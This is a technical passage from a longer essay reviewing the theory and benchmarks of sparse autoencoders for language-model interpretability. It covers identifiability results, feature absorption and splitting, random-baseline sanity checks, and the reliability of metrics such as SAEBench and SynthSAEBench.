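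The triangle from the toy model meets this condition only when one feature is active at a time, because any two of its directions are independent but all three together are not. If two features can be active together at any strengths, the activations fill the plane. We could then rotate the triangle by 10 degrees and still build every activation from at most two directions, so we couldn't identify the real triangle by counting active features.

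The data also have to contain enough different combinations of features. If two features always occurred together in the same proportion, nothing would distinguish them from a single feature. The proofs for this criterion require roughly $(s+1)\binom{k}{s}$ activations for a dictionary of $k$ entries with $s$ active at a time. With 4,096 entries and 40 active, that is about $10^{98}$ activations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

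Gribonval and Schnass (2010) used the L1 criterion, which adds up the strengths instead of counting them. Such results typically need only about $k \log k$ activations, or roughly 5,000 for a dictionary of 768 entries. But Sun and Huang point out that most of them are local, meaning that no dictionary close to the true one is better, though one further away could be. Most also cover only dictionaries with no more entries than dimensions, which leaves out superposition. Spielman and colleagues (2012) went beyond uniqueness with an algorithm that recovers both matrices from sparse data in manageable (polynomial) time, as Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) note in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*.

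Sun and Huang's own theorem is global and allows more entries than dimensions. Their criterion combines the L1 penalty with a term for the volume of the dictionary, and the strengths must be spread out enough to meet a precise geometric condition. They put the number of activations required at about $(k^2/m)\log(k^2/m)$ in $m$ dimensions, which is about 220,000 for 4,096 entries in 768 dimensions. The number required also depends on how many entries are active, which this rate leaves out. With 40 active, the probability bound behind the rate only becomes useful at around a billion activations, though researchers have trained SAEs on more than that.

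The theorem's assumption that $X = AS$ exactly is a bigger problem, because real SAEs leave a noticeable share of the variance unexplained. The optimisation problem is also NP-hard, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to find the best solution. Even someone who knew the dictionary would need a further condition to be sure of finding the correct strengths.

### Features that almost never occur together

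*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an SAE closer to those that people train. Its encoder and decoder weights are tied, and it has no biases or L1 penalty. The paper assumes that each feature is absent with the same probability, independently of the others. As this probability approaches 1, the true feature directions minimise the reconstruction error if no two of them overlap positively. If the SAE also has exactly as many latents as features, no other dictionary does equally well.

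When features do occur together, an SAE with the true directions can still get their strengths wrong. Cui and colleagues give the example of the triangle with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which the SAE measures as 0.3, 0 and 0. In another example, two features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions, and a third with strength 0.5 is perpendicular to both. The SAE outputs 0.2, 0 and 0.5, so the weakest feature looks like the strongest. It reconstructs this activation perfectly, even though the squared error in the strengths is 1.28.

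The SAE causes only part of this error. The three directions of the triangle sum to zero, so strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 produce the same activation as 0.4, 0.2 and 0. No method could distinguish the two sets using the activation alone. A better encoder could return 0.4, 0.2 and 0 instead of 0.3, 0 and 0, but it could not recover the original 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.

The conditions for recovery are narrow. In $d$ dimensions, a set of directions with no positive overlaps can have at most $2d$ members, so the theorem covers at most 1,536 features in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. Researchers expect far more features, so they train dictionaries many times that size.

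One spare latent is also enough to destroy uniqueness. Suppose an SAE for the triangle has four latents instead of three, pointing both ways along each coordinate axis. It reconstructs every point in the plane perfectly, although only one of its latents matches a true direction. Nobody knows how many features a real network has, so an SAE trained on one may have spare latents.

These four latents also seem to contradict a broader claim by Cui and colleagues, that the true directions minimise the error at any level of sparsity if they form opposite pairs or polygons. The claim holds for opposite pairs, but when two of the triangle's features are active, the true directions leave an error that the four axis latents avoid.

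As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose weighting the reconstruction error so that an activation's coordinates count less when they mix more features. They report that this makes latents more monosemantic. The weighting can't restore strengths that have already cancelled, though, and I expect it to make more sense for MLP neurons than for the residual stream, where the choice of coordinates is arbitrary.

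### Matching how often a feature occurs

Chen and colleagues build their theory around the biases that Cui and colleagues leave out. They also model an activation as a sparse sum of feature directions with nonnegative strengths. For instance, when a language model is about to predict the word "burglary", the sum might include directions for "muddy footprint" and "broken window".

In a later version of the work, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) report that latents reliably learned a single feature when they were active about as often as that feature occurred. They call this neuron resonance. A latent that is active much more or less often than a feature can't track it accurately. If a feature occurs on 1% of inputs, a latent active on 10% must be responding to something else at least nine times out of ten, and one active on 0.1% must miss at least nine in ten of the feature's occurrences.

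Their training method, bias adaptation, controls these frequencies directly. A latent's bias determines how closely an activation must match before the latent turns on, so lowering the bias makes the latent turn on less often. The method adjusts each bias during training so that the latent turns on rarely but doesn't stop entirely. Chen and colleagues prove that this recovers every feature if the data follow their model and meet certain conditions, and they believe it is the first such guarantee for an SAE training algorithm. It is an advance on theorems about which dictionary has the lowest loss, because gradient descent may never reach that dictionary.

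They tested a practical variant on language models with up to 2 billion parameters. They report that it reconstructs activations as efficiently as TopK and that its latents recur across training runs as reliably as those of SAEs with an L1 penalty. Their view of TopK and L1 agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, in which L1 gave the most reproducible latents but the worst reconstructions. But nobody knows how often a real language model's true features occur, so researchers can't check whether the frequencies match.

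### Would a second training run agree?

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* uses a different definition of identifiability that doesn't require known features. An SAE is nearly identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and strengths, up to the order and sign of the latents. Researchers can measure this on any network. It is a minimum requirement, since two runs that disagree can't both have found the true features, but two runs could agree and both be wrong.

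The paper names three obstacles to agreement. Ordinary latents can't be negative, so SAEs often learn two latents with opposite directions where one could be enough. The dictionary may contain latents that overlap too much for their strengths to be unique. And the encoder, which does little more than one matrix multiplication, may be too simple to find the best few latents for an activation. This problem is hard even when the dictionary is known.

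The theory deals mainly with overlap. Classical results require a dictionary $D$ to roughly preserve the length of every sparse list of strengths $z$:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

where $\delta$ is small. For two directions of length 1, the smallest possible $\delta$ is the size of their overlap. For all three directions of the triangle it is 1, because equal strengths add up to zero, and the condition then guarantees nothing. Checking every combination of latents in a large dictionary is impossible. The paper therefore checks only combinations that could matter for the data, which it gets by pooling the active latents of any two inputs.

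The paper proves that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionaries and strengths if both meet this condition, reconstruct activations well, and use their latents in varied enough combinations. The differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error approaches zero. When the researchers later checked the proof with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, they found that their original assumption about how varied the combinations must be was too weak, and they replaced it.

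A separate theorem shows that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable strengths. Its proof uses a dictionary in which two pairs of latents span the same plane, so an encoder could swap one pair for the other without changing the reconstruction. The example is contrived, but latents that tile a circle representing the weekdays would allow a similar swap.

The researchers made three changes to a TopK SAE, one for each obstacle. AbsTopK keeps the largest latents by absolute value and lets them be negative. A penalty then discourages overlap between latents that are likely to be active together. Finally, a new encoder revises its choice of latents over five steps. They tested these on synthetic data with a known dictionary and on activations from Pythia 160M, using 4,096 latents with 40 active. "Agreement" is the number of latents active in both of two runs divided by the number active in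 either, after matching the latents of the two runs:

| SAE | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: agreement | Pythia: error | Pythia: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 11% | 0.166 | 40% |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 49% | 0.177 | 63% |
| AbsTopK with overlap penalty | 0.318 | 49% | 0.179 | 53% |
| The same with five-step encoder | 0.001 | 99.7% | 0.148 | 38% |

On synthetic data, the better encoder solves the problem almost completely. A slow classical search over the AbsTopK dictionaries also raised agreement from 49% to 91%, which confirms that the simple encoder was the bottleneck. However, some of the earlier gain from TopK to AbsTopK comes from the test's design, because the synthetic strengths could be negative. A TopK SAE would have needed two latents for each of the 4,096 true directions, but it had only 4,096 latents in total.

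On Pythia, the better encoder gave the lowest error and the worst agreement. The SAE with only the first change was the most stable. The researchers suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, but acknowledge that 4,096 latents may be too few. Real activations also may not be sparse sums from one fixed dictionary. In that case, there would be many good ways to reconstruct them, and training a more powerful encoder could lead to a wider range of these.

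### A classical algorithm catches up

Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs over classical dictionary algorithms partly because SAEs scale better. A post from the Stanford AI Lab challenges that reason with a new version of KSVD, a 20-year-old algorithm. KSVD holds the dictionary fixed while it chooses a few entries for each activation, then holds those choices fixed while it updates the entries, and repeats. It resembles k-means clustering, except that an activation can belong to several clusters at once.

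A straightforward implementation would take an estimated 30 days or more to learn a useful dictionary for a language model. The new version, DB-KSVD, takes 8 minutes. Its developers report that it is competitive with SAEs on all six metrics of SAEBench, a collection of tests for dictionaries.

The developers suggest that if two such different methods score about the same, both may be close to the best possible under this formulation of the problem. That is plausible, but similar scores could also mean that the tests can't detect the differences. They also don't show that the two methods found the same latents. If the developers are right, better optimisation won't fix much, and the remaining faults come from the goal of sparse reconstruction itself.

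### What the best dictionary has to look like

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies that goal directly, without assuming any true features. He argues that a language model's activations are too varied for simple assumptions about how they arise. He takes the loss to be the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, with non-negative latents and decoder directions of length 1, and asks what must be true of any solution that no small change can improve. Each activation gets the latent strengths that minimise this loss, without an encoder.

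One of his conditions concerns pairs of latents. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the directions of latents 1 and 2, and let $m_2$ be the average of latent 2's strength $z_2$ over all inputs. For two latents, the condition amounts to

$$\min_{z_1=0}\frac{z_2}{m_2}\ \le\ 1-\cos\theta\ \le\ \max_{z_1=0}\frac{z_2}{m_2}$$

where the minimum and maximum are over inputs on which latent 1 is off. The same must hold with the latents swapped. In words, latent 2 has to vary enough while latent 1 is off.

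Rare, independent latents easily meet the condition. If latent 2 is active at strength 1 on 1% of inputs, its average activation is 0.01. The ratio then ranges from 0 to 100 whether or not latent 1 is on, while the middle term is never more than 2.

Suppose latent 1 stands for dogs and latent 2 for labradors. Every labrador is a dog, so latent 2 is always zero when latent 1 is off, and both ends of the inequality are zero. The condition then holds only if $\cos\theta = 1$, which means the two latents have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a parent latent and a child latent that is active only when the parent is.

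### The price of a labrador

We can see why by working out the L1 penalty. Suppose the dog direction $d$ and the labrador direction $l$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and a labrador input has the activation $d + l$. If each direction has its own latent, both latents are active at strength 1 and the penalty is 2.

Tilt the labrador latent slightly, so that it points along $l + \epsilon d$. It now supplies a little of the dog component, and the dog latent can fall to $1 - \epsilon$ on labradors without changing the reconstruction. Decoder directions must have length 1, so the labrador latent has to grow to $\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}$ to compensate. The cost becomes

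$$(1-\epsilon) + \sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}$$

For small $\epsilon$ the second term barely changes, so the cost falls almost as fast as $\epsilon$ rises. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ it is about 1.62. At $\epsilon = 1$ the dog latent does not fire on labradors, one merged latent points along $d + l$, and the cost is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect throughout, and nothing along the way stops training from reaching this final state, which is absorption.

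The tilt adds no reconstruction error only because labradors are always dogs. If the labrador feature sometimes occurred without the dog feature, the tilted latent would add an unwanted dog component on those inputs, and the dog latent couldn't cancel it because its activation can't be negative.

After absorption, the latents are "labrador" and "dog, but not labrador", which are never active together. Dorrell shows that mutually exclusive latents with perpendicular directions are stable as long as some inputs activate none of them. Feature splitting reaches the same kind of solution by giving every breed its own latent. On this account, absorption and splitting are two forms of the same effect, and neither is evidence about whether the network represents hierarchies.

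Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Among about 3,700 latents that were active often enough to test, none of the 14 million ordered pairs violated it. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the test catches only perfect hierarchies. For a latent active on 1% of tokens, a single ordinary activation while the parent is off gives a ratio of about 100, far more than enough to pass, so a pair with one exception in thousands passes.

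The SAE did fail the condition on data unlike its training data. It had 146 violating pairs on activations from layer 4, and it also had violations on French and German text and on code. One latent responded to foreign words such as "Le Monde Diplomatique" in English text. On foreign-language text, it was active so often that some ordinary grammar latents were never active without it. The condition may be most useful as an easy check for SAEs that don't suit the data.

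### Leftover error and opposite latents

A related condition limits what a dictionary can leave in the reconstruction error. A concept can stay there if it varies widely while each latent is off, and a stronger L1 penalty makes this easier. But a dictionary with a dog latent can't leave the labrador concept entirely in the error, even if the two directions are perpendicular. The inputs that activate the dog latent lie, on average, partway towards the labrador direction. Tilting the dog latent towards labrador therefore improves the reconstruction without increasing the L1 penalty, so the latent comes to represent "dog, with some labrador mixed in".

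Dorrell measured how close real SAEs come to breaking this rule, on a scale where anything up to 1 is allowed. Scores were 0.19 to 0.35 on most of the ordinary text he tried and 1.0 to 1.9 on code. The latents responsible fired mostly on whitespace in code, but most of them responded to formatting and fragments of characters in ordinary text.

The theory also explains the pairs of dense latents with opposite directions that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma 2. Suppose a quantity is spread evenly between 0 and 10 along one direction. An SAE with a decoder bias of 0 can represent it with one latent, at an average L1 penalty of 5. Setting the bias to 5 requires two opposite latents, one for values above 5 and one for values below, but reduces the average penalty to 2.5. The best bias is the median because it minimises the average distance to the data.

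If the quantity takes its lowest value on more than half of inputs, or its highest value on more than half, that value is the median and one latent is enough. Otherwise the optimum needs exactly two latents, however the values are distributed. When the penalty is small, neither latent is active on more than half of inputs, which matches what Sun and colleagues observed. An opposite pair can therefore represent one dense variable, so we shouldn't conclude from such a pair that the network has two opposing features.

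### Does splitting ever stop?

The labrador calculation applies to any activation that uses two latents with different directions. If latents are plentiful, a third one that points at the activation reconstructs it equally well with a lower L1 penalty. In a large enough dictionary, latents therefore keep splitting until every activation uses at most one. Activations that lie on the same ray from the decoder bias can share a latent, so the limit is one latent per ray. Activations closer to the bias than the penalty weight $\lambda$ use no latent.

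Dorrell illustrates this with points arranged in a cross. A dictionary with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm. In an earlier abstract of *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, he wrote that larger SAEs can stop splitting, but his short answer in the later text is that splitting goes on indefinitely. Both answers are defensible because the outcome depends on how many rays the data have. Two activations of a real language model rarely point in exactly the same direction, so splitting there would stop only at close to one latent per activation.

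That is the useless dictionary that Gao and colleagues warned about, and with unlimited latents an L1 penalty would favour it. Latents have to be reusable because the dictionary's size is limited. This also changes how to interpret the result of Cui and colleagues. If features occur only one at a time, each feature is a ray, so a dictionary of rays is a dictionary of true features, but this no longer holds once features combine.

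Dorrell's experiments on real SAEs cover only pairs of latents and some larger samples, and his theory describes ideal dictionary learning instead of SAEs with particular encoders. The ideal and the ordinary SAE coincide when the decoder directions are perpendicular, but superposition rules that out. TopK SAEs also don't usually have an L1 penalty, although limiting the number of active latents rewards merging "dog" and "labrador" for a similar reason. His conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet all of them and still be poor.

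The theories differ most in what they assume about the data:

| Theory | Assumes | Covers | Proves | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer | few active features, independent directions, very many combinations | dictionaries with the fewest active entries | only the true directions do best | no language models |
| Gribonval and Schnass | low overlap, no more entries than dimensions | dictionaries with the lowest L1 cost | no better dictionary lies near the true one | no language models |
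| Spielman and colleagues | sparse strengths | one classical algorithm | it recovers dictionary and strengths in polynomial time | no language models |
| Sun and Huang | exact sums, well-spread strengths | L1 cost plus a volume term | only the true directions do best, even with more entries than dimensions | synthetic data |
| Cui and colleagues | no positive overlaps, features almost never together | SAEs with tied weights and no biases | the true directions minimise the error, uniquely if latents and features are equal in number | SAEs with the reweighted loss |
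| Chen and colleagues | sparse sums with non-negative strengths, plus further conditions | SAEs trained with bias adaptation | training recovers every feature | language models up to 2 billion parameters |
| *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* | low error, limited overlap, varied combinations | pairs of SAEs trained on the same data | both have nearly the same latents and strengths | synthetic data, Pythia 160M and an image model |
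| Dorrell | no true features | ideal dictionary learning with an L1 penalty | no strict parent and child latents, and one latent per ray in the limit | toy data and SAEs on GPT-2 small |

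## Do the tests of dictionaries measure what they should?

No theorem yet guarantees that an SAE trained on a real language model finds the network's own features, so researchers have to judge dictionaries by testing them. They have no list of true features to compare the latents with, so every score instead measures a property that a good dictionary should have, such as low error or latents that people can describe, in the hope that bad dictionaries lack it. Three studies from 2026 show that bad dictionaries often have these properties too.

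### The standard scores

Papers on new SAE designs usually report explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs the average activation scores 0. The score is only meaningful alongside L0, the number of active latents, because reconstruction is easier with more of them. Loss recovered instead measures how the reconstruction affects the network's predictions. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this measure.

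Neither score looks at what the latents represent. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined reconstruction with seven other tests in what is now the standard suite for comparing SAEs:

- Automated descriptions: a language model reads passages that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. Using only this description, a language model then predicts which new passages activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions.
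- Sparse probing: for a labelled concept, such as whether a review is positive, researchers pick the $k$ latents whose average activity differs most between examples and counterexamples. They train a linear classifier on those latents alone and report its accuracy, usually for $k = 1$.
- Absorption: this extends the first-letter test to every layer of the network. It also counts cases in which several latents share the absorbed letter, or in which the main latent is active but too weak.
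- Spurious correlation removal (SCR): researchers train a classifier to recognise a profession from biographies in which, say, every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman, so the classifier partly learns gender. They switch off the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the lost accuracy on balanced data returns.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP): researchers train a classifier for each of several professions and switch off the $N$ latents that matter most to one of them. The score is the damage to that classifier minus the average damage to the others.
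- RAVEL: researchers replace some of the latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo", using a learned choice of which to replace. The score averages how often the model now places Paris in Japan and how often it still gives French as the language there.
- Unlearning: researchers force latents that are especially active on biology texts to negative values. They check whether the model gets worse at questions about hazardous biology without getting worse at other subjects.

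Karvonen and colleagues ran the suite on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents each. Good reconstruction didn't predict good results on the other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but at the usual values of L0 they did best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. As dictionaries grew, reconstruction and description scores generally rose for every design, while absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. The best L0 also differed between metrics. TPP and RAVEL scores were highest at an L0 above 400, whereas latents were often easier to describe at a low L0.

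Karvonen and colleagues warn against averaging the metrics into one number, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary. Metrics can disagree without being faulty, since a dictionary may suit one purpose and not another. It would be a much bigger problem if dictionaries that had learned very little also scored well.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested explained variance on data whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and built each activation by adding about 20 of them, with strengths around 1. They gave four SAE designs the correct number of latents and the correct L0, so a wrong guess about either could not cause a failure. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

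When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly, but the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. In a second version, some features occurred on one input in 16 and others on one in 300,000. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

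The second version is the cleaner evidence against explained variance, because SAEs with the same score differed about fivefold in how many features they found. Finding only 7–9% of features is less bad than it sounds. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An SAE that finds only the most common features could still describe most of what happens in a typical activation, but it would be a poor tool for an auditor looking for rare dangerous behaviour.

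The task may be unfair, because its 100 dimensions are probably far more crowded than a real model's activation space. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give a formula for the overlap between a random direction and its nearest neighbour. By this formula, the average overlap for 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions is about 0.36. Their own synthetic data have an average of 0.15, and they estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would need a billion features to reach even that level.

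Crowding makes it hard to tell which features are present. Suppose 20 features are active with strength 1, and we project the activation onto the direction of an absent feature. The 20 small overlaps add up to a random number with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20/100}$, or about 0.45. Roughly 40 of the 3,180 absent features will have a projection above 1, the average for a feature that is present. An ordinary encoder would often activate the wrong latents even if it had the true directions.

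Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data could only be harder, because the features in their data occur independently and real features don't. This argument ignores the crowding in their data, which makes the task harder in another respect. The TopK result nevertheless shows that the equal-frequency task is solvable. BatchTopK differs from TopK only in how it divides the active latents among inputs, and should, if anything, be better suited to data in which the number of active features varies. Its failure therefore seems to come from the solution that training reached, not from a lack of information in the data. The result doesn't show whether training would fail in the same way on a real model.

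### Dictionaries with random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. The first freezes the decoder at its random initial directions while the encoder learns. The second freezes the encoder, so the inputs each latent responds to are set at random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. The third, called "soft-frozen", lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. If the usual scores detect feature learning, fully trained SAEs should score clearly better than all three.

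The headline results are close. Trained SAEs scored 0.90 for descriptions, 0.72 for probing and 0.72 for editing (the RAVEL test), against 0.87, 0.69 and 0.73 for the restricted ones. But these figures come from the best restricted version on each metric, and no single version does well on all of them. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

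| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing tasks, so with five latents the soft-frozen SAE loses over a third of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Across the study's models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three training runs per SAE. "Match" is therefore not a fair summary of the table, although the scores nearly match in some columns.

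In the editing column, an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the country but would always preserve the language. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore poor. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, every SAE scored between about 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. Editing barely worked there, so the small gaps between SAEs don't show that random parts are as good as trained ones.

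Calling the restricted SAEs "random" also understates how much they learn. A soft-frozen direction can rotate by 37 degrees, enough to give it an overlap of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to its starting direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a latent has practically no chance of reaching an overlap of 0.8 with a given feature, but 0.6 could be enough for editing. When they raised the minimum overlap with the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, the possible overlap with a perpendicular feature fell to 0.31 and the editing score fell to 0.68.

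Freezing the decoder still lets the encoder learn, and some metrics depend only on the encoder. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE so that every latent got another latent's direction. This ruined the reconstruction, but the probing score only went from 0.858 to 0.857 and the description score stayed at 0.790, while RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. The frozen encoder is therefore the more informative baseline for probing and descriptions. With one latent, it scored 0.64, about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got by reading single coordinates of the activation without an SAE.

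On some other tasks, training makes a large difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses latents to match related items, such as statements in formal mathematics, giving more weight to rare latents. A trained SAE beat a random encoder of the same width and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. The paper set its criterion for success before running the comparison. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites a causal test in which trained dictionaries did much better than a dictionary with a frozen decoder. The test uses a known circuit that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name.

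So SAEs do learn something, although the usual tests may barely detect it. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs with random parts also score close to trained ones on Gemma, and conclude that TopK succeeded on synthetic data only because the setup was simple. But they base this conclusion on the same scores that they consider unable to detect feature learning. A trained TopK SAE could have found many of Gemma's features without scoring much higher than one with random parts.

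### Synthetic data with families of features

SynthSAEBench consists of artificial activations with known features. It is meant to be more realistic than earlier synthetic data, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 34 features active at a time, and feature frequencies that follow a power law.

To make some features occur together, the generator draws a bell-curve number $g_i$ for each feature and activates the feature if

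$$g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the feature's frequency and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. Without further changes, the features would be independent. But each $g_i$ is partly a mixture of 25 random numbers that all features share, so features with similar mixtures tend to be active together. The effect is mild in the standard settings, where a typical correlation between two of these numbers is only about 0.05.

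The generator imitates hierarchy more strongly. It arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, each with a root and three generations of descendants, and gives every parent four children. A child can be active only if its parent is, just as an animal can be a labrador only if it is a dog. At most one child of each parent can be active at a time, and its strength rises and falls with the parent's. Because these rules sometimes switch children off, the generator raises their initial frequencies to compensate.

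Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately trained SAEs with too few latents (4,096), because they think real dictionaries always have fewer latents than there are features. They measured quality with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and F1. MCC pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. F1 measures whether each latent is active at the right times. Both are necessary because a latent can have the right direction but be active at the wrong times.

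The name MCC is easy to misread, since *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) uses it for the match between learned and true strengths. Under this version, an SAE that activates the wrong ten latents can get the same score as one that activates all 100 and relies on differences in strength. Checking separately which latents are active distinguishes the two.

No design came close to a perfect result. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction, with F1 peaking at about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the same features, so the activations contain information that the SAEs fail to extract. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the linear representation hypothesis. That must be right for these data, which were constructed to satisfy the hypothesis, but SAEs trained on real models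 could suffer from both problems.

### Better reconstruction from the wrong features

Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1, the opposite of Matryoshka SAEs. Their encoder chooses the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left.

The triangle shows why this helps reconstruction. When features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, an ordinary encoder with the true directions estimates both strengths as 0.5 and leaves 25% of the squared length unexplained. Matching pursuit also starts with 0.5 for feature 1, but it subtracts that contribution before estimating feature 2. It then gets 0.75 for feature 2, and the error falls to 19%. A third step returns to feature 1, adds 0.375 and cuts the error to 5%. Further steps approach the correct strengths of 1 and 1.

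With a learned dictionary, the same flexibility can hide mistakes. If the encoder chooses the wrong latent first, later latents can correct the resulting error, even if the features they stand for are absent. An ordinary encoder can't make such corrections because it scores all latents against the original activation at once. The more the latents overlap, the more likely one of them is to fit the remaining error by chance. This reduces the pressure on training to find the true directions.

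Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by varying the number of dimensions, originally 768, between 256 and 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. Explained variance then fell for the other designs but rose for matching pursuit, while matching pursuit's MCC and F1 got worse. They infer that matching pursuit fits the accidental overlaps between features. They didn't trace its individual choices of latents, but it is hard to think of another reason why more overlap would improve reconstruction.

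This seems to conflict with *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, in which a five-step encoder almost perfectly solved a synthetic task. Dictionary size may explain the difference. That task had as many latents as true directions, so an SAE could in principle account for everything in an activation. SynthSAEBench has four times as many features as latents, so some of the activation always comes from features without a latent. A flexible encoder can then reduce its error by using its latents to imitate those features. Real models probably also have more features than latents.

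Rankings on synthetic data also depend on how researchers train the SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench with the settings from their earlier experiment. TopK came first again, but Matryoshka came last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hadn't included TopK and had adapted the Matryoshka training to revive more dead latents. A low score in either study could therefore be partly due to the training settings.

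### Which metrics track true quality?

A benchmark with known features can also test the metrics. Chanin, who helped create both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, checked six metrics. He repeated each one on the same SAE with different random seeds, followed the scores during training, and compared them with true quality on synthetic data. The six include sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5.

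The table gives his results for a public SAE on Gemma 2 2B. The third column shows how far apart two SAEs must be, with one run of the metric each, before the difference is unlikely to be noise. The last column is the rank correlation with MCC across SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. A range covers several kinds of synthetic task:

| Metric | Score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with MCC |
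|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 | not tested separately |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 | 0.65 to 0.76 (with 4 latents) |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 | needs real text |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | needs a real model |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
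| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 |

SCR and TPP do badly. For TPP with 10 latents, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score. With 500 latents, both scores fell as training continued, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary from the true features, but on SCR with 10 latents it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A likely reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents for the unwanted concept, so switching off ten also removes useful information. TPP with 500 latents looks better in the table, but its correlation was even higher on features too rare for the SAEs to represent, where it should have been near zero.

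Sparse probing is the best of the metrics that Chanin could compare with the ground truth, and sae-probes is the most reliable overall. But sparse probing can't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE can therefore have high accuracy even when its latents differ considerably from the true directions.

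Small improvements are harder still to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each and compared them on 34 scores. Only seven scores showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded random variation, and four of those measured reconstruction. A researcher who tests each variant once could easily pick a winner by luck. The same noise affects the comparison with random parts, where the gap in single-latent probing is 0.03 and the smallest gap that one run can reliably detect is 0.035.

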